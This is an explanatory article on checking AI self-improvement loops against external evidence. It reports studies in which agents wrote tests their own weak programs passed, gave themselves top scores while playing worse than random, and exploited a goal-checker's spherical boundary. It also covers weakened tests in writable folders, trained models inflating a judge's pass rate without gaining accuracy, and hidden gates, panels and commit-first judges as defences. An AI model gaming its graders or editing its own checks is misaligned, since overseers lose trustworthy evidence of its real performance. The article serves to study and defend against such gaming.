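# How to check AI-driven improvements against external evidence

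## What makes a standard external to an improvement loop?

AI-driven improvement is the use of AI systems to propose, test and select changes to AI systems, sometimes including themselves. An early example is EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It worked largely because its user read its output and removed the unproductive rules by hand, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

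Much of that judging is now automatic. Google's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that writes programs and keeps the ones with the best automatic scores. It has produced faster routines for multiplying matrices and new scheduling methods for Google's data centres. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls AlphaEvolve the clearest existing case of AI output feeding back into AI development.

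In an improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or another AI system, scores them and keeps some of them. Such a loop can raise its scores without making anything better. In the survey *Agentic Evolution*, Microsoft's Sico Team asks whether the signal that drives improvement stays reliable as the system changes. Checking this requires a standard that the loop does not control. Control has several parts, so a test can be external to the loop in one respect but not in another.

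### One round of the loop

Take an invented coding agent whose job is to fix bugs. It consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and a harness, the code around the model that supplies its instructions, runs its tools and stores its notes. The agent may rewrite the harness. Its developer has collected 100 bugs from open-source projects, each with tests that fail while the bug is present and pass once it is gone. With the present harness the agent fixes 60 of them. One round then goes like this:

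1. Propose. The agent reads the logs of its 40 failures, finds that it often hands in a fix without running it, and writes a new harness that runs every fix first.
2. Score. The agent attempts the same 100 bugs with the new harness. A program runs the tests and counts 64 fixes.
3. Promote or discard. The higher score wins, so the new harness replaces the old one. Had it scored 58, the loop would have thrown it away.
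4. Start again from the kept version. The agent reads the 36 remaining failures and proposes its next change.

The incumbent is the version currently kept, and a promotion is the decision to replace it with a candidate. The grader is whatever assigns the score. In this example it is a program that runs tests, but in other cases it is a set of reference answers, a person, or another AI model (a model judge). The improver is the part that proposes changes. Here it runs on the same harness it edits, so a promotion can change the improver too.

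Suppose that 50 rounds later the incumbent fixes 80 of the 100 bugs. A customer with a new bug cares instead about whether the agent is more likely to fix that bug than it was at the start. A promotion is false if it makes the agent no better at the tasks that matter. False and real promotions look the same in the loop's own record, because in both cases the score went up and the loop kept the new version.

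### The development signal and the audit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish between using a score as a development signal and using it as an audit. The development signal guides the loop's choices. For the bug-fixing agent, it is the count out of 100, together with the failure logs. An audit is an evaluation of the result that played no part in those choices. For example, the developer could set aside 200 other bugs before the first round and use them only after the last round, to test both the first harness and the final one. If the share of bugs fixed rises from 60% to 66%, the gain on the audit is six points, compared with twenty on the development signal, before any allowance for chance.

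Those 200 bugs are held-out tasks only as long as nobody uses them to make decisions, including decisions other than promotions. If a developer uses scores on the 200 bugs to pick the best of the last five harnesses, or tunes a time limit on them, the audit becomes another development signal.

Stopping the learning before the test also helps. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes this as offline evaluation, in which the system first improves on training tasks, then attempts held-out tasks with updates switched off. Some benchmarks apply this method to harnesses much like the invented one. HarnessOpt-Bench compares the loop's selected harness with the initial one on separate tasks, and HarnessDev freezes the code before running it on unseen tasks.

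*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) builds the same separation into a design for credit decisions. The improvement engine may edit only the harness of the agents that handle applications. The gate that admits changes has no access to one part of the task pool or to a window of cases from after a shift in the data. The paper also lists the threat of "objective capture", in which a single judge supplies both the loop's goal and the evidence for the audit. To address this, the design computes both from fixed labels.

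### Four questions about independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor's independence should be graded, whereas professional codes treat it as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. The lowest score is the audit's overall grade. An improvement loop needs a slightly different list of questions because it runs repeatedly and can learn from earlier audits. It is enough to ask who chose the tasks, what grades them, who can alter the test, and how much of the result the loop receives.

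If the bug-fixing agent writes the 200 audit bugs itself, it will probably write kinds it already handles. If the developer takes them from the same projects as the first 100, the bugs will be new to the agent, but a harness tuned to those projects will still do well. Both problems are least likely if an outsider picks the bugs from other projects after the last round.

Even when the test bugs come from outside the loop, the agent can exploit a flaw in how its fixes are graded. Suppose it has found that it can often pass a project's tests by catching an error and hiding it. The trick will work just as well on new bugs with the same kind of tests, though a maintainer who reads the patches may well reject it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a similar failure in a robotics loop by Jiaming Wang. The loop accepted a new skill only after trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, yet in 123 rounds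 the robot never succeeded at its target task. The program that judged whether the robot had reached its goal used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface. The fresh scenes didn't remove this flaw in the grader. Switching to a different model as the judge may not fix such flaws, since judges from different makers can share errors.

Even when the bugs come from a stranger and the tests are excellent, the agent's score can be corrupted if the harness can write to the folder that holds the tests. An edit that weakens a test raises the score, so the loop will keep it. The developer can also tamper with the results, for instance by dropping awkward bugs after seeing them. Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence grades are useful here. They give the lowest grade to the agent's own account of what it did. Next come logs that the provider can change but the agent cannot.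 Above those are records whose later alteration would show, because an outside witness holds a fingerprint of them. The highest grade goes to records made inside protected hardware, where the provider could not have fabricated them. An unaltered record may still be incomplete, so a signed log of the first 150 bugs is good evidence about only those bugs.

A test that looks independent can fail to be external because of what it returns to the loop. An outside body might pick the bugs, pay maintainers to grade the patches and keep everything on its own servers, but publish a score for every entry. If the loop enters each candidate and promotes whichever scores higher, the outside body has become the loop's development grader, even though the body itself has not changed. A-Evolve-Training, one of the systems that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, used a public leaderboard inside its loop. Its development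 score reached record highs while the external target did not improve, and its developers did not claim self-improvement. The amount of information returned also matters. One pass or fail after 50 rounds gives the loop little information, a score every round gives it much more, and a full log of failures gives it the most.

An audit kept outside the improvement loop may still not be fully independent of the system it checks. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026), the audit ran only after the agent's instructions had finished evolving, and the researchers used none of its results to change them. But model judges did part of the grading, and the researchers acknowledge a risk of circularity when a judge belongs to the same model family as the system that wrote the changes.

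The lowest-score rule, which rates a standard by its weakest answer, suits improvement loops well because selection tends to exploit any weakness in a test. A loop that keeps the higher-scoring version will do so whether the gain came from a leaky folder or a better harness. The rule is less suitable for an audit whose results never return to the loop. A flaw in such an audit can mislead readers, but it cannot shape the agent unless the development signal has the same flaw and has already shaped it. Even a test with strong answers to all four questions can measure the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander call a secure audit of this kind "well-attested irrelevance".

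### The kinds of external evidence

Besides hidden bugs, red teams and outside evaluators can also check the agent. A red team is a set of people or systems assigned to make it fail. An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a system or reviews how the developer builds and uses it. The speeds and costs below are rough comparisons based on the work each kind of check involves, not measurements.

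| Kind of evidence | What it observes | Time to a result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data and hidden tests | Performance on tasks the loop has not met | Close to the loop's own scoring time, once the tasks exist | Collecting and checking tasks; replacing them as they wear out |
| Public benchmarks | Performance on a common set of tasks, comparable across systems | Hours to days | Low for each user, because someone else built the test; upkeep falls on the builder |
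| Red teams | Failures that a determined attacker can provoke | Hours for automated attacks, days to weeks for people | Skilled labour or computing time, plus checking each finding |
| Outside evaluators | The system and the developer's practices, as far as access allows | Weeks to months | Expert staff, secure access, legal agreements |
| Users and incidents | Effects in real use, including uses nobody thought to test | Days for common faults, years for rare ones | Cheap to gather, but users bear the harm |
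| Regulatory requirements | Whether the developer has met set duties and can document it | Months to years | Compliance work for developers, skilled staff for authorities |

Fast tests are harder to keep independent of the improvement loop. If a hidden test returns a score within an hour, a developer can easily consult it before promoting each new version, but the test then becomes part of the loop and is no longer an audit. Slow evaluations are harder to use this way, but their results go out of date. If the bug-fixing agent completes one round an hour, a six-week outside evaluation ends about a thousand rounds after the version it examined.

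Repeated checks are also hard to compare if the auditors' tools change between them. When a red team finds fewer failures than last time, the system may be safer, or the team may have a new detector or an outdated attack generator. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors keep versions of their own agents and prompts and evaluate them alongside the system.

### A better product or a better improver

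So far the audit has concerned the product, that is, whether the last harness fixes more bugs than the first. People who speak of recursive self-improvement usually mean something stronger, that the agent has also become better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate product claims from process claims like this one. Process claims also include whether gains build up over rounds and whether they recur when someone reruns the loop.

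A rising score doesn't show whether the improver got better. If the first ten rounds gained ten points and the last ten gained two, the improver may have become worse, or it may have become better while only hard bugs remained. Gains can also grow when the improver hasn't changed, because it has arrived at a harness that happens to be easy to improve. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, warns more generally that a successor can score higher because of accumulated experience or a stronger starting system, even if its improvement mechanism is no better.

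We can find out whether the round-50 improver is better than the original by giving both identical copies of the first harness and the same budget of proposals and computing time, then auditing the harnesses they produce. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) splits this into two tests. One gives both improvers the same experience and compares how well they use it. The other lets each gather its own experience within equal limits, so the comparison also includes skill at gathering it. The new improver must also produce a gain of its own, since it could beat the old one merely by doing less damage.

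Such comparisons have had mixed results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report one in which the developers of MetaRSI made two copies of a released system. The updated improver added 7.2 points to one copy, and the original improver added 4.9 to the other. The developers of AIDE² compared an agent that their system had discovered with one that human engineers had built, using three seeds for each side. The two sides ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

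### What loops now change, and what scores them

Published loops target much more than harnesses. Ren and colleagues sort them by whether they update the model's weights or the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Updating the weights is slower but consolidates gains across tasks, while changes around the model are faster and easier to undo. In the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, 393 of the 1,250 papers concern systems that improve while in use, 340 concern training on signals or data that the system generates, 318 concern improving the evaluator, and 139 concern automating research. Chen, Wang and Qu sorted the papers mostly by keyword rules, so these figures show only roughly where researchers are active.

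Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked more closely at 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 52 change part of the system that runs the loop. An AI assistant made most of the classifications, so these numbers are also approximate.

In almost every paper that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, a program or model generates the improvement signal, while people review outcomes and control deployment. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) likewise finds that humans still largely set the goals and the criteria for success. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals by reliability, with proof checkers at the top, then tests and other feedback from running code, then model judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answer. They observe that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

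People are involved at the start and end of the process, with machines in between. Among the 90 studies, only one relied on human raters alone for its audit. In 34, the development signal included judgments by the system itself or by a model judge. Fourteen let the system change its own evaluator, scoring rules or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to constrain the changes.

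## What goes wrong when a loop marks its own work?

An agent that writes its own tests can raise its score by improving the program or by ending up with tests that the program passes more easily. The second can happen without cheating, since the agent may test only easy cases or build the same mistaken assumption into both the program and the test. Scores from different rounds also stop being comparable once the tests change. Chen and colleagues point out in their census of self-improvement studies that a development score can then rise only because the criterion changed.

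*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the marks an agent gives itself can differ from its real performance.

### High marks for losing programs

The agents in this experiment worked on old Atari video games such as Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each agent wrote a program to choose the moves and a file of tests for that program. Each run began with a weak program and lasted ten rounds. In each round a language model read the current code and test results, then submitted new versions of both files.

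For the audit, the researchers scored the final program on 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games differed slightly from the ordinary version, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

With no protection against bad edits, GPT-5.5 gave its Breakout programs a self-score of 1.00, the maximum. In the hidden games they averaged 7.4 points, against 1.7 for random play and a human reference of 30.5. Across seven models and five games, all 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the results were worse than random play. Six of those 15 come from Pong, where losing every point gives −21 and random play gives −20.7, so they were at most 0.3 points below random. The shortfall was larger in other cases, such as Seaquest, where GPT-5.5 scored zero against 68 for random play and again gave itself 1.00.

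Some agents never found a useful strategy and wrote tests that their poor strategy passed. Others found a good strategy and then overwrote it. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout, so the loop's record didn't show when the hidden score fell.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules to make the self-written tests stricter. One allowed the agent to strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, four of the six models had a lower average under each rule than with no rule. Neither rule compares the new program with the one it replaces, so an agent can add harder tests of the wrong kind, or beat the trivial baseline, with a program that has lost skills the old one had.

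### How much the agent's own evidence can settle

Perhaps the agent should simply study its evidence more carefully. Guo and colleagues give a limit on how far that can help. Consider everything the agent can see about a proposed change, including code, test results and logs. Some patterns in this evidence are more common with good changes than with harmful ones. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest such difference in probability that any pattern shows. It is 0 if good and harmful changes produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 if their evidence never overlaps. For any rule that decides from this evidence alone:

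false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

The false rejection rate is the share of good or harmless changes that the rule rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of harmful changes that it accepts.

Suppose a rule accepts a share *a* of the good changes and a share *b* of the harmful ones. By definition, *a* − *b* cannot exceed TV. The two error rates are 1 − *a* and *b*, so their sum, 1 − (*a* − *b*), is at least 1 − TV.

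If the total variation distance (TV) between the evidence from good changes and the evidence from harmful ones is 0.2, the rates of rejecting good changes and accepting harmful ones must add up to at least 0.8. A lenient rule that accepts 90% of good changes must therefore accept at least 70% of harmful ones. If half of all proposals are harmful, at least about 44% of the changes that rule accepts will be harmful. A strict rule that accepts only 10% of harmful changes can accept at most 30% of good ones. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate by raising the other, and better analysis of the same evidence can't bring their sum below 0.8.

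Self-written tests can still be useful. When they track the real goal closely, TV is near 1 and the bound rules out very little. The bound doesn't give the value of TV for any actual loop, but it does explain why adding tests may not help. A hundred more tests of the same easy kind can leave good and harmful changes just as hard to tell apart.

### A hidden check that returns one bit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose adds evidence from outside the agent's control. They call it SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but those tests no longer decide promotions. A round works as follows:

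1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The harness runs the new program and the incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games, which the agent can neither see nor change.
3. The loop promotes the candidate unless its average falls below the incumbent's by more than a set margin. The margin is a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage of the incumbent's score, whichever is larger.
4. If the candidate fails, the loop restores the incumbent's program and tests together.
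5. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted its change.

Suppose the margin is 10% and the incumbent averages 20 points. Any candidate that averages at least 18 will replace it.

These hidden games decide promotions, so they are part of the development signal, although Guo and colleagues call them an audit. The actual audit is the separate set of games that the researchers used only for reporting.

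Two further conditions help show which parts of SEAL matter. One keeps the rollback but bases it on the agent's own tests. The other uses SEAL's hidden games but shows the agent the numerical scores. The table gives the final Breakout scores in the audit, averaged over three runs. The figure after each ± is half the gap between the best and worst run.

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
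|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Exceeded time limit | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

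SEAL gave a higher average than no protection for all six models. The figures for individual models are much less certain, since Doubao's three SEAL runs span 52 points. SEAL also scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons on three other games. It scored slightly lower in one, and the remaining two tied at the lowest possible Pong score.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the hidden games and how much from rollback, because results differ widely between experiments. In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of proposals under each condition. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with rollback based on self-written tests, and 15.4 with SEAL, so most of the gain came without any outside evidence. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the unprotected loop then lost 6.9 points on average, compared with about half a point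 for the other two. In the main experiment, shown in the table, three models did worse with the self-test gate than with no protection. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with that gate there and 19.9 in the smaller experiment.

Hiding the scores also helps some models more than others. When the scores were revealed, Doubao did about 22 points worse and GPT-5.5 about 7 points worse. For the other four models, the difference was between zero and 3.4 points. An agent that sees numerical scores can start fitting its program to the hidden games. Even single-bit answers reveal some information over many rounds, and promotion rules such as REUSE are meant to limit this.

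A sealed check can also rank two versions wrongly. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second promotion raised the score on SEAL's hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, while the audit score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected the next 19 candidates, which prevented further damage but kept a version that was worse than the previous one.

### Small losses that add up

SEAL allows a margin because scores from a limited number of games vary by luck, and requiring a clear gain would discard many harmless edits. But SEAL compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so each promoted candidate becomes the standard for the next one. If the margin allows a 2% loss and the loop accepts ten such losses in a row, it keeps 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the original score. After 35 such losses, about half the score is gone, although no single step counted as a clear regression. This is a worst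 case, because a real loop will usually accept some gains too.

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. A drug trial may aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the approved drugs can get steadily worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined this risk for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time.

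One simulation used a program that classifies patients as having a disease or not. It measured the program's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure without lowering the other by more than five percentage points. The simulated manufacturer submitted updates that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, switching between the two each time. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates both measures are 1.25 points lower, and after twenty they are 12.5 points lower. In the simulation, both measures ended well below where they started when the approval rule tested each update only against the latest approved version.

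Testing against the first model doesn't solve the problem either. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between decline and recovery. A rule that compared each one only with the first model performed much like approving everything. Once later models have surpassed the first, a new one can lose much of that improvement and still match the first.

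The rules that prevented bio-creep required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. Feng and colleagues also limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time, since a long series of tests will let some through by chance. In their simulations, these rules still approved most of the useful updates.

A loop like SEAL could borrow the idea by keeping its promoted versions and testing each candidate against the best of them as well as the incumbent. A 2% margin would then limit the total loss to about 2% from that best version, apart from measurement error. This would require more hidden runs in each round. The statistical guarantees also depend on new data. Feng and colleagues test on newly collected patient data, whereas SEAL reuses the same hidden games. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms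 in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier guarantees hold only while the data keep coming from the same distribution, and it looks for approval rules that can cope with change.

### When the outcome lies outside the agent's work

An agent that writes a game-playing program can test it by running the game. For many other goals, such as attracting customers, nothing in the agent's files shows whether a change worked. Park and Choi (2026) studied such a task in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, where an agent edited the sign-up pages of a web service to persuade more visitors to register. The visitors were simulated, and a separate program that the agent could not access calculated registrations from four features of the pages: a clear sign-up button, page size, the number of steps and the length of the text.

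Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to promote a change, with three runs of six rounds for each. In all 54 rounds, the agent said that its change was an improvement, but in 56% of them registrations did not rise. The agent made the same claim whether or not registrations rose, so the claim had a TV of zero as evidence, and a gate that relied on it accepted every change.

In the first three rounds of one of these self-judged runs, the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear sign-up button, and registrations rose from 33 to 104. It then added customer endorsements and an extra email box, which many web designers would recommend. Registrations fell to 91, but the loop accepted each of these changes too. Across the three self-judged runs, registrations fell on average from a peak of 95.0 to 76.7, a drop of 19%.

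The second gate was a stronger model used as a judge. It read the complete files and the changes between versions, and its instructions were to reject by default and beware of decorative edits. It accepted four of the ten harmful changes (40%) and rejected three of the eight useful ones (37.5%), and its runs ended at 86.7 registrations. The two error rates add up to about 0.78, close to the example with a TV of 0.2, but they come from only 18 rounds.

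Better information removed the judge's errors. Park and Choi gave the agent a different task with five requirements that anyone could check in the pages themselves, such as a form with an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge accepted no unproductive changes. The self-judged loop still accepted every change, half of which achieved nothing. Judges can have other faults, including errors they share with the agent, but in the earlier task the judge's main problem was not knowing how visitors would respond.

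The third gate promoted a change only when simulated registrations rose, and its runs ended at 113 registrations on average. The average was 110 when the agent received only an accept-or-reject answer, so withholding the numbers made little difference. This gate accepted no harmful changes, but that was guaranteed because the same count decided promotions and measured the outcome. Relying on this count also meant that the gate favored removing email verification, which increased registrations. The model judge had rejected such a change because it would admit unverified accounts, and a real business might well reject it too.

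Park and Choi's experiment is a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulator's settings determine how often a plausible edit does harm. The only evidence from real users is one anonymised case, in which a web service ran a self-judging agent for 61 rounds over six weeks. The agent approved all 57 rounds it evaluated, while new visitors, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The case had no control group, so Park and Choi present it as motivation for the experiment.

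### Outside tests that the robot passed

These results favour tests that the agent can't change. The robotics loop that failed at its target task for 123 rounds already allowed only people to change its tests. In that loop, described in Wang (2026), *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, coding agents wrote skills and installed vision models for a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot's target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. A new skill first had to fix the recorded failure that prompted it, and then went through trials on fresh scenes and the held-out task.

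The spherical boundary that the agent learned to exploit was not the only fault. The tests also required no improvement when the old version already did as well as the fresh scenes could measure. About two dozen changes entered the system this way because they fixed failures that the agent had already studied. Chance also affected the comparisons. When the harness reran those in which the old and new versions had differed, nearly half of the differences did not recur.

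A more basic problem was that the tests judged individual skills, while the task required about fifteen steps in sequence. Wang expresses the effect of improving one step like this:

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at that step × chance of completing the rest

Suppose a new grasping skill raises success at that step from 50% to 80%. If the robot reaches the step in 10% of attempts and completes the rest of the task in 5% of the cases where the grasp succeeds, overall success rises by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.15 of a percentage point, which is too little to notice in a few trials. Something similar happened in round 118, when an improved grasp performed better in repeated comparisons on unfamiliar scenes, including the held-out task, but the next five rounds still produced no success.

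Early failures also kept the loop from learning about later steps. In the last twenty rounds, the robot failed at finding the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. Its vision models could recognise shelves but could not tell which was the top one. The agent tried to work this out with geometric rules, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. A general vision-language model identified the correct shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The loop added models of this type near the end, but no skill ever called them.

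Unlike the Atari agents, the robotics agent did not write its own tests, and some of the skill improvements it recorded were real. But the loop had no promotion test that connected those skills to the complete task. Even counting completed tasks would have needed care, because the robot sometimes succeeded by accident. In a simpler task, placing an item in the sink, it succeeded mostly when it dropped the item elsewhere and the item happened to fall in.

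The outside standard also changed. People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every skill change the loop accepted, and Wang twice changed the model or settings behind the agents. The study documents these faults, but it covers a single run in one simulated kitchen, so it cannot measure how much each fault contributed to the failure.

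## When does an outside grader repeat the loop's own mistakes?

An audit on new tasks can still overstate an improvement if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. Suppose a model judge scores the invented bug-fixing agent by reading each patch and the agent's explanation of it, and gives too much credit for long, confident explanations. Over 50 rounds, the loop keeps harnesses that produce such explanations. The developer then audits the final harness on 200 new bugs, but uses a second model with the same weakness as the grader. The agent explains its new patches in the same style, so the second model also scores them too high.

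### How a shared bias enters the audit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a formula for the size of this error. Let *u* be the system's true average score. The development judge adds a bias *b*, the extra credit it systematically gives for features such as length or polish, plus some random noise. The audit grader adds its own noise and a multiple of the same bias:

development score = *u* + *b* + noise

audit score = *u* + λ*b* + noise

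The coefficient λ (lambda) measures how strongly the audit grader shares the judge's bias. It is 0 if the grader's errors have nothing to do with that bias, and 1 if the auditor uses the same judge in the same way. Now subtract the first system's audit score from the last one's. If the audit noise averages zero for both systems, this leaves:

audited gain = true gain + λ × growth in the judge's bias

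Suppose the agent has truly improved by 2 points, the judge's bias in its favour has grown by 10, and λ is 0.6. The development score rises by 12 points and the audited score by 8 (2 + 0.6 × 10). Six of those 8 points are bias, but a developer who sees only the two scores may conclude that the loop overfitted a little and that most of the gain is real.

A constant bias doesn't affect the measured gain, because the subtraction removes it, even if the judge overrates every harness by ten points. But selection makes the bias grow, because the loop keeps changes the judge scores highly. If every accepted change adds at least 0.1 points of bias and λ is 0.6, then 50 accepted changes inflate the audited gain by at least 3 points. A larger audit doesn't correct this, because extra tasks reduce only the noise. The formula requires both graders to score on a common scale, and real biases may not fit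 a single coefficient.

### A pass rate that rose without better answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a judge's bias can grow. The experiment used Qwen3 language models and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. A model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 unseen questions with a hidden answer key.

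For a model with 4 billion parameters, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average over three runs, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. In a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge passed, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, since the training method and data were the same in both cases.

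Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a short format without working through the problem. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a weak system leaves more room for inflation. When the models could reason first, they got 76% to 88% of answers right and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. In a repeat with Google's Gemma model, three of five runs showed the inflation. The 74-point gap shows how bad the problem can get under unfavourable conditions, and a typical loop may do much better.

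A loop that only selects, without training, can also widen the gap between a judge's pass rate and the true one. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge pick the best. When the judge had 16 programs to choose from instead of one, the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests barely changed, rising from 27% to 29%. The judge's pass rate exceeded that share by 20 points with one program and by 59 points with 16.

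*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found similar results with a range of models and judges. In one case, the judge's acceptance of answers to held-out questions rose from 0.57 to 0.91. No combination of model and judge showed a clear gain in accuracy when the model gave its single most probable answer, and accuracy fell under weaker judges.

Accuracy gains could also mislead in that experiment. Two of the models gained 13 and 23 points when they chose their words with some randomness, as they did during training. Their most probable answers improved by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Training had mostly made the models give their usual answer more consistently. Auditors should therefore state how they sampled answers, because a developer who already uses the most probable answer would see little of this gain.

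### Judges from other model families

Zhou also gave the trained model's answers to judges not used in its training. The published pass rates allow a rough estimate of λ for each judge. In the table, bias growth is the rise in a judge's pass rate minus the change in accuracy, and λ is that growth divided by the original judge's bias growth. The figures use pass rates from the run with the least inflation and accuracy averaged over the three runs.

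| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Bias growth (points) | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original judge) | 65% → 91% | 20.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 20.0 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 15.9 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 12.8 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 5.5 | 0.26 |
| All three families must accept | 44% → 55% | 7.3 | 0.35 |

The larger Qwen judges shared most of the original judge's bias. The Gemma judge shared less, but it accepted so many wrong answers from the start that it had little room to get worse. A low λ means only that a grader doesn't repeat one particular bias. Llama has the lowest λ but was still a poor judge. After training, it accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two.

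Combining judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. Now suppose half the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge independently accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half overall, but all three accept 36.5%.

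On the maths problems, judges from all three families accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. Most of that overlap arose because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. The correlation was stronger for code, where all three judges accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors.

Making the panel part of the loop was worse. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of its wrong answers that passed the whole panel rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before this training and 85% after. A developer who used Qwen3-14B as the outside auditor would have seen a large improvement, even though the model's accuracy hadn't changed.

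### Making the judge answer first

How an auditor uses a judge can matter more than which company made the judge. Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute each answer and reject it when unsure, but it still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. When the same model had to write down its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a plausible answer first had apparently biased the model's own calculation towards that answer.

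Committing first works because a judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 7% in Zhou's experiment.

The method works only if the judge can solve the task. On the coding problems, having the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also requires an answer that can be matched exactly, which a research paper or a page design doesn't have. And if the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's wrong answer may match the agent's.

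### Graders that change with the agent

So far the development judge has stayed fixed while the agent learned to get higher scores from it. Some loops change the judge too. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue for changing it in an essay about their own system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine. They mainly argue that a loop cannot usefully continue once every candidate passes its test, because the scores no longer show which candidate is better. They compare a good grader to a teacher who keeps a lesson at one level until the student masters it, then makes it harder.

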